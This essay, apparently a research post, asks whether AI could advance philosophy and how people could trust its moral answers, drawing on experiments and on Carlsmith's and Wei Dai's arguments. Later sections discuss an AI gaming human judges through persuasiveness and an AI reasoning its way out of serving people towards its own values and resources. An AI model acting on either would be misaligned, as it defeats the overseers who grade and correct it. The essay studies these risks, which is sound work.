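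This has an advantage over the ladder, because an AI can't win the contest by flattering a judge. The results of experiments and forecasts don't depend on what anyone finds persuasive. The difficulty is the last step, which assumes that the rules that work best on checkable questions also work best on questions we can't check.

Some rules may not affect the contest's results. Imagine two AIs that reason identically about physics, mathematics and future events. In ethics, one trusts the intuition that the repugnant conclusion is false, and the other trusts the principles that lead to it. They will get the same score on every checkable question. The contest can eliminate careless or biased AIs, but it can't distinguish between these two.

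As Bentham's Bulldog points out, though, human intuitions often go wrong because of general biases, and the contest might expose those. For example, people tend to neglect the size of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and this bias also makes their forecasts less accurate. An AI without it might have better moral intuitions too. But this would help only with intuitions that are mistaken because of such biases.

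Cryptographers provide some rough evidence about how well good reasoning transfers to philosophy. Dai, who has worked in cryptography, says that cryptographers need to be highly intelligent and careful, yet most don't seem to be particularly good philosophers. Dai guesses that philosophy also takes good philosophical intuitions, but can't say much about what those are. This is one person's impression and depends on Dai's own idea of who is good at philosophy.

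The evidence is mixed on whether skills that AI models learn on checkable tasks carry over to looser questions. One commenter on the prover-estimator work thinks experience with current models already gives a strong reason to expect that they will carry over usefully. Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index have risen along with general ability, but extended reasoning barely improved models' ratings of Cooper and colleagues' critiques.

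Researchers could test the assumption before relying on it. They could choose the best rules using only mathematics and physics, then check whether the same rules also do best in forecasting, and then in fields where evidence arrives slowly, such as history or economics. If the ranking stayed much the same as the fields became less like mathematics, it would be more reasonable to expect it to hold in philosophy. If the rules that did best in physics were only average in economics, there would be little reason to trust them in ethics.

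### Tests on history

Past philosophy offers something closer to an answer key. Researchers could train a model only on texts written before a certain date and ask it a question that philosophers made progress on later. If the model produced the later idea, they could train a new model on modern texts with the same methods and have more confidence in its answers to open questions.

Several suitable models now exist. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has about 7 billion parameters and learned only from texts up to 1913. It compares TypewriterLM with similar models, including GPT-1900 and the larger Talkie-1930, whose names give their cutoff dates. The basic version of TypewriterLM needed 1.24 bits to predict each byte (roughly one character) of text from before its cutoff and 1.60 bits for later text, about 30% more. This comparison is a useful check because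 later texts in the training data should narrow the gap, although changes in language also make later texts harder to predict.

An earlier and much smaller model, GPT-1914, learned from books published between 1880 and 1914. According to *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), it imitated the style of the period much better than a modern model did, but wrote less coherently. Its training cost only about $1,440. Predicting or imitating old prose is very different from having a new idea, so we can't yet tell from these measurements whether such a model could do philosophy.

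Turing's definition of computation would make a good target. It dates from 1936, so it should not be in Talkie-1930's training data. Researchers could ask the model to define exactly what a person can calculate by following rules. If it did, mathematicians could try to prove that its definition covers the same functions as Turing's. This would be an objective way to grade an answer to what was once a conceptual question.

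Ideas can leak into tests with other targets too. In 1963 Edmund Gettier convinced most philosophers that justified true belief is not always knowledge. TypewriterLM's cutoff is fifty years earlier, but Bertrand Russell had already described a similar case in *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912. A man believes that the late prime minister's last name began with a B. He is right, because the prime minister was Henry Campbell Bannerman, but he believes it only because he thinks it was Balfour. A model could repeat Russell's example without discovering anything. The question can also give the answer away, since asking for a counterexample to a definition suggests that there is one.

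If a model trained on old books failed to anticipate Turing, the failure would also be hard to interpret, because the model might just have had too little training data. GPT-1914 learned from 26.5 billion tokens, while developers train modern models on trillions.

The most serious limit is that philosophers have to agree on the later idea before anyone can use it to grade a model. They agree mainly on formal results and refutations of specific views, so the tests would mostly measure a model's ability to produce those. A model trained on texts from 1913 might also arrive at moral views that are common today. That would be impressive evidence that the model could anticipate how opinion would change, but people would still have to argue about whether opinion had improved.

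### Agreement between separately built models

Bentham's Bulldog would also compare the answers of AIs trained in different ways, and trust them most where they converge. How much their agreement is worth depends on how likely they would be to agree if they were wrong. Let $A$ mean that the models agree on an answer. The odds that the answer is right should rise by a factor of

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{right})}{P(A \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

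Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right before anyone consults the models. If they would agree on it 60% of the time when it is right and 5% of the time when it is wrong, their agreement multiplies the odds by 12 and raises the chance to about 92%. But if they learned from the same books and would agree on it 90% of the time when it is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong, their agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.125 and raises the chance to about 53%.

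Today's models are probably closer to the second case on many questions, and their near-unanimous preference for taking one box in Newcomb's problem could be an example. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, a weighted vote among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy.

When a panel of similar AI judges discussed a debate, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. This happened even when the judges who were right had started out more confident. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern. Similar models can therefore reach agreement because those with the right answer abandon it, so researchers should record each model's answer before the discussion.

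Models would give more independent evidence if they were trained on different texts. Researchers could train one on European philosophy written before 1900 and another on Chinese or Indian philosophy written before much contact with Europe, then compare their answers to a question such as when deception is wrong. These models would be small because little text is available, and they would still share whatever all human authors have in common. But if they agreed, shared training texts could not be the reason.

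Researchers can also estimate how often models agree when they are wrong by asking them difficult questions with known answers. If models from different companies often give the same wrong answer, their agreement about ethics deserves little weight. Bentham's Bulldog suggests another approach, which is to trust conclusions that very different methods support. The ladder and Shulman's proposal would have to be kept separate for this to work, because using the same base model for both would bring back shared errors. Even well-separated models could converge only if the question had one best answer.

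The table lists what each method would check and how people could tell if it was failing. Most of the warning signs come from questions with known answers, so a method could pass these tests and still fail on the questions people most want answered.

| Method | What it checks | What it assumes | What would show it failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Whether an answer survives the best objections a capable opponent can find | The opponent can locate flaws, and the dispute ends in a step the judge can settle | Judges often choose the wrong side when the answer is known |
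| Escalating ladder | Whether each generation reasons better than the last, in the last one's judgement | Every generation can recognise reasoning better than its own | Grades keep rising while accuracy on checkable questions falls |
| Shulman's proposal | Which rules of reasoning do best on checkable questions | The same rules work best on other questions | The winners in one checkable field do no better than average in another |
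| Tests on history | Whether a way of training leads a model to ideas that philosophers later accepted | No later text has leaked in, and the accepted ideas are mostly right | The model succeeds only where its texts already contained the idea |
| Agreement between models | Whether separately built models reach the same answer | They would seldom make the same mistake | They often give the same wrong answer to checkable questions |

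## Would an AI's answer count as progress if people could not follow it?

An AI could do well on every reliability test people devise and still defend its answer to a philosophical question with an argument nobody can follow. Mathematicians already accept computer-checked proofs that no one has read, because they trust the program that checked them. If the question is which beings matter morally, people would have to decide whether to trust the AI's answer. They would also have to consider whether the question has a single right answer, a doubt that seldom arises in mathematics.

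### Taking a moral conclusion on trust

In Pierson and Gibert's podcast episode *Are there moral experts?*, the Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath compares two ways of learning something surprising. When physicists say that there is no such thing as "up", people believe them, even though it seems obvious that there is. If a student sleeps through the argument in a lecture by the philosopher Peter Singer and wakes to hear that people owe as much to distant strangers as to those close to them, it seems strange for the student to believe this just because Singer said it.

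It isn't strange for a student to trust a history lecturer about which Nazi was morally the worst, because the student is relying on the lecturer's knowledge of what each of them did. McGrath is interested in pure moral deference, where both people know the same facts and one trusts the other's moral judgement. She sees nothing wrong with this in principle and thinks people can gain knowledge from it. She thinks the difficulty is identifying the moral experts.

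Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, argues that someone who accepts an expert's correct answer may still not understand why it is correct. Suppose someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds a buyer online who would pay $300. A reliable friend says it would be wrong to break the promise, so the seller now knows what to do. For Hills, understanding why it would be wrong takes further abilities, such as explaining the reason in one's own words and reaching the right conclusion in similar cases. With those abilities, the seller could work out what to do about a car promised to a neighbour, or notice that the reason no longer applies if the uncle has changed his mind, instead of having to ask the friend again.

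Hills also thinks that an action has less moral worth if someone does it only on another person's say-so. But she accepts that people with poor judgement may do better to follow advice than to think for themselves.

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) replies that people rely on others' moral judgement all the time, often for good reasons. One example is a couple wondering whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding. Because one answer would save them money, a friend may judge the matter better than they can, and further thought may only help them talk themselves into that answer. People can also learn from advice, as when a junior doctor gets better at reading X-rays by asking an experienced colleague about the difficult ones.

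Sliwa's defence does not extend to controversial questions. If experts disagree about whether a painting is a real Monet, its owner can't settle the matter by asking one of them. Likewise, she says, someone who became a consequentialist on another person's word would not be justified in the belief. Many of the questions people would most like AI to answer are controversial. To rely on its answers, people would need separate evidence that it judges such questions better than the experts who disagree.

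*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the suspicion of moral deference as a suspicion of deferring to an equal. If that is right, deferring to an AI should seem less odd once people have good evidence that it reasons better than they do.

### Why people can trust physicists

Few people who accept the theory of relativity could check its equations, but they have other grounds for believing it. Rival physicists examine one another's work and can build a reputation by finding a serious error. Satellite navigation also depends on clocks that engineers have corrected for relativity. Without the correction, its positions would be wrong by kilometres within a day, so people have some evidence for the theory when their phones find the right street.

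An incomprehensible answer about ethics would lack both kinds of support, because human experts couldn't check the argument, other AIs might make the same mistakes, and no device would stop working if it were wrong. People would have to rely mainly on the AI's record on other questions. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems count as authorities because they have proved reliable, but favours treating what they say as only part of a person's total evidence. Sliwa makes a similar point about human experts. If a trusted doctor recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache, the patient should weigh the advice against everything else they know about cyanide.

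A version of the odds calculation for agreement between models shows how such weighing could work. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions of a certain kind correctly with probability $r$, whichever answer is right. When it endorses a conclusion, a person's odds that the conclusion is true should rise by a factor of

$$\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the factor is 9. Someone who was undecided should become 90% confident. Someone who gave the conclusion only a 5% chance should raise that to about 32%, and someone who gave it a 0.1% chance should still give it less than 1%. This protects people from accepting monstrous conclusions too easily, but it also makes them slower to accept conclusions that seem monstrous but are right. The calculation also needs a value for $r$, which people can measure only on checkable questions, so they would face the same difficulty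 as with Shulman's proposal.

*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) discusses the idea of AI as a "moral microscope" that detects moral facts people can't see for themselves. It cites Klincewicz and Frank's objection that without a reliable account of how anyone comes to know moral facts, such an AI may mistake a bias for a fact. Users of a real microscope can test it on objects whose details they already know. People could likewise test an AI on moral questions that nearly everyone answers the same way, but this would not reveal a bias that affected only the harder questions.

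### How people respond to an AI's moral advice

People may accept what an AI tells them before they have evidence that it is reliable. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested this with everyday dilemmas in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. In the first of three experiments, 189 people read short pieces of advice, all written by GPT-4o. Some believed the advice came from ChatGPT, and others believed it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read altruistic advice. The supposed philosopher was no more persuasive than the AI, although participants rated him as more reliable.

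In the second experiment, 490 people first tried out an AI adviser that the researchers had set up to be either useful or useless. When asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated its advice −33 on average, on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the useful version. Both groups then read the same prepared advice about a dilemma, supposedly from the adviser they had just used. The researchers detected no difference between the groups in how far people changed their answers.

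In the third experiment, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, though absurd reasons may have made it less so. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge an AI's responses one at a time and defer to those that seem good enough. The evidence comes from small matters, such as selling a laptop or a used car, and people may be more careful about larger ones. But if they aren't, an AI could spread a moral conclusion quickly without improving anyone's understanding, and counting how many people agreed would overstate the progress.

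*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) warns that people who leave moral decisions to AI may lose the ability to make them. An assistant that only applies its users' own principles may just repeat their views back to them. On this account, people improve only when the AI shows them sound and convincing moral reasoning. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* adds that testimony can pass on moral understanding if it is cooperative and the listener does more than defer. An AI tutor might therefore give people some of what Hills thinks they lose, if they have time for the lesson and can follow the argument.

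People may have to make some decisions themselves, even if an AI would decide correctly. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, respect for that person's dignity requires a moral agent to take responsibility for the decision. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, also thinks people should make certain decisions, because AIs lack consciousness, which affects relationships and responsibility. These arguments are about who decides, so they still allow people to learn from AI. A judge could use an AI's research on punishment, for example, but would need to understand it well enough to take responsibility for the sentence.

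### If there is no single right answer

Some philosophical questions may have no objectively right answer for an AI to discover, but Carlsmith thinks people may still care a great deal about how AI answers them. Carlsmith compares extending a concept to unfamiliar cases with out-of-distribution generalisation, in which a machine-learning model has to handle inputs unlike any in its training data. A model that learned to recognise dogs from daylight photographs may fail on an infrared image, but there is still a fact about whether the animal is a dog. With a moral concept, several ways of extending it may fit the familiar cases equally well, and there may be no further fact to decide between them.

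People try to reach reflective equilibrium by adjusting their judgements and principles until they can accept all of them together. Carlsmith's example of using pigs in medical experiments can show how this works. Suppose a woman thinks it is acceptable to experiment on pigs but not on newborn babies. To explain the difference, she tries the principle that a being deserves protection if it can reason well. But a pig can probably reason better than a newborn, so the principle doesn't support her judgements. If she decides that the ability to suffer is what matters, the principle protects pigs as well as babies, so she has to change her mind about the experiments. If she decides that being human is what matters, she can keep both judgements, but the principle would leave an intelligent alien without protection.

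Two people could start from the same two judgements and reach different equilibria. One might give up experiments on pigs while the other accepts the conclusion about aliens, and neither need have reasoned badly. Carlsmith therefore wants AIs to do "human-like philosophy", the kind people would endorse on reflection. If that depends on particular human habits of thought, teaching it to an AI may be more like introducing someone to a culture than teaching them science.

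What counts as progress in ethics depends on what makes an answer right. If ethics has objective answers, an AI might find one that people would never accept. If the right answer is instead the one people would reach on reflection, it is right partly because they would endorse it. An AI could still find that answer first by predicting what they would conclude, but people would have trouble confirming the prediction without doing at least some of the thinking themselves.

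Phillips (2020), reviewing McGrath's book *Moral Knowledge*, describes two of her objections to reflective equilibrium. The first is that people can know that slavery is wrong without any systematic reflection. The second is that someone who began with the judgement that people must occasionally kill at random could make all their views consistent without being justified in holding them. Phillips accepts the first objection but answers the second by treating reflective equilibrium as a standard for a whole society's deliberation. Individuals could then rely on moral views that others had helped to work out. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay made the related criticism that it could be a mistake to build reflective equilibrium into the definition of human-like philosophy, though Carlsmith says only that philosophers typically work this way.

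### An AI might know how people reason and reason differently

Carlsmith distinguishes an AI's capability to do human-like philosophy from its disposition to do it. A lawyer who has studied a judge for years may predict the judge's rulings well, but would not necessarily rule the same way in the judge's place. Similarly, an AI might know how people would extend a moral concept and still extend it differently when it acts. Tests of how well models predict experts' ratings mainly measure capability, so a high score would not show how a model will reason when it makes a decision.

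Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be capable of human-like philosophy eventually, since AIs that surpass people at everything would also surpass them at this. But the capability might not arrive in time for the earlier systems that people use for safety research. He worries more about whether AIs will be disposed to do this kind of philosophy.

Ethics offers unusually little feedback for training a disposition. Developers who want an AI to forecast the distant future can grade its forecasts for next month, and those who want it to assess a new technology's safety can start with low-risk cases. In ethics, they can observe that people's views have changed or converged, but not whether the new views are right. An AI may also be less likely to pick up human-like philosophy from its other training if that philosophy is peculiar to humans rather than something any intelligent species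 would arrive at.

Carlsmith suggests training AIs on examples of people extending a concept while making a real decision. These examples may be more useful than academic papers. Researchers could also let an AI reflect on its ethical views, and perhaps modify itself, in a secure setting to see what views it ends up with. Tools for reading a model's internal computations might show whether it reached an acceptable answer by reasoning people would trust.

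### Dai's objections

Wei Dai commented that Carlsmith's essay does not emphasise the difficulties enough. Human examples and evaluations are slow and expensive to produce, and in philosophy developers have no trustworthy ground truth to check them against. Dai doubts that existing or foreseeable methods can solve these problems.

Dai also thinks human judgement is unsafe as a target for a superhuman optimiser. As an illustration, suppose a judge's score for an argument is the sum of its real quality and an error, which depends on how persuasive the argument is apart from its merits. If quality and error vary independently and follow normal distributions, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$, the share of a high-scoring argument's lead over the average that comes from quality is, on average,

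$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

If quality and persuasiveness vary equally, half of an answer's lead in score reflects better quality. If an AI learns to vary its persuasiveness three times as much as its quality, only a tenth does. The scores would then be a much weaker guide to quality, even though the judge was no worse than before.

Dai has so far found methods for helping judges do better underwhelming, at least from public reports, and these methods may face special difficulties in philosophy. Debate protected a weak judge in Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment, but nobody has shown that it would do the same for a judge of ethics. Dai also worries that an AI might seem philosophically competent while lacking some important part of human philosophy. Carlsmith expects the capability to come eventually, but people might rely on the AI before it does.

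Dai's objection about conflicting human traditions also implies that much of human philosophy is wrong, so an AI that faithfully copied it would copy the errors. Carlsmith compares the question of whose philosophy an AI should follow to the question of whose wishes it should serve, and takes no strong position on either. The comparison makes the goal clearer for any one group, but leaves open how groups with different traditions should share one AI.

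In another discussion, someone told Dai that people would notice if AIs were bad at philosophy and would not willingly hand power to them, just as nobody would employ AI mathematicians who couldn't do mathematics. The same person saw bad philosophy as one case of a general problem, AI work that looks good but isn't, and gave economic policy as another. Dai answered that countries can probably recover from bad economic policies. The comparison with mathematicians also assumes that people can tell when an AI is bad at philosophy, and persuasive errors would make that difficult.

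### Could good philosophy make an AI less loyal?

Dai has argued that an AI that did philosophy well might also come to doubt that it should serve people. This could happen even if there are no objective moral truths. Suppose an agent's real values are those it would hold in reflective equilibrium. An AI's equilibrium might differ from any human's, and the AI could then have reason to follow its own values.

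Dai thinks a wise person who was unsure about ethics would try to avoid moral catastrophes and gather generally useful resources until moral philosophy had made more progress. A philosophically competent AI might do the same for itself. Developers could train it not to, but Dai suspects this might push it towards the view that there are no objective moral truths, because that view is the most compatible with being certain that serving people isn't wrong.

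The argument holds only if an AI's philosophical beliefs can affect what it tries to do. Another participant in these discussions expects aligned AI to be an assistant with no philosophical views of its own that it wants to act on. Doubt is also not always a reason to disobey. A person can be unsure about every theory of ethics and still keep promises, and an AI that doubted its own moral judgement as much as people's might reasonably accept their corrections.

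Dale and Saad suggest evolutionary debunking arguments as a test case, since accepting them would require drastic changes to human values. They argue that if an AI became unaligned in response to such arguments, it would probably be vulnerable to other kinds of alignment failure too. Developers could present the arguments to a model in a controlled setting and see whether its behaviour changed. The results would be hardest to interpret for an AI whose reasoning people couldn't follow. If it said that some common practice was wrong, people would have no direct way to tell whether it had made a moral discovery or drifted away from human values.

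### How human attention limits the pace

A passenger can benefit from a better jet engine without knowing how it works, so engineering can advance much faster than the public learns about it. Some conceptual questions may be similar. If a sufficiently trusted AI found a better decision theory, other AIs could use the theory in negotiations while only a few specialists tried to understand it. But if progress in philosophy consists mainly of better understanding, as many philosophers think, an answer that nobody can follow contributes little until someone explains it.

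The pace then depends on how many people have to follow each answer. Suppose $N$ people can each work through $m$ of an AI's answers in a year, and each answer counts as progress once $k$ of them have understood it. The number of answers that can count each year is at most

$$\frac{Nm}{k}.$$

Imagine 10,000 philosophers who can each work through 20 answers a year. If only ten of them have to understand each answer, the group can divide up the work and get through 20,000 a year. If all of them have to understand every answer, the group can get through only 20. Doubling the number of philosophers would double the first figure but leave the second unchanged, and a faster AI would raise neither unless it also helped people understand the answers.

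Questions about how to govern a world with superintelligent AI may be closer to the second case, because the people who will live under the arrangements have a claim to consider them and accept or reject them. In the earlier comparison, conceptual work lost its lead over engineering once human checking took about a tenth of the original time. Wide public reflection could easily take longer than that.

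AI could raise $m$ by shortening its arguments, choosing examples that suit each reader and answering questions immediately. If it cut the time people need to understand an argument from ten working days to two, the limit would rise fivefold. But an AI that explains well may also persuade well, so agreement would not show that readers had understood. Hills's account suggests it would be better to ask them to explain the conclusion in their own words and apply it to a case the AI hasn't discussed.
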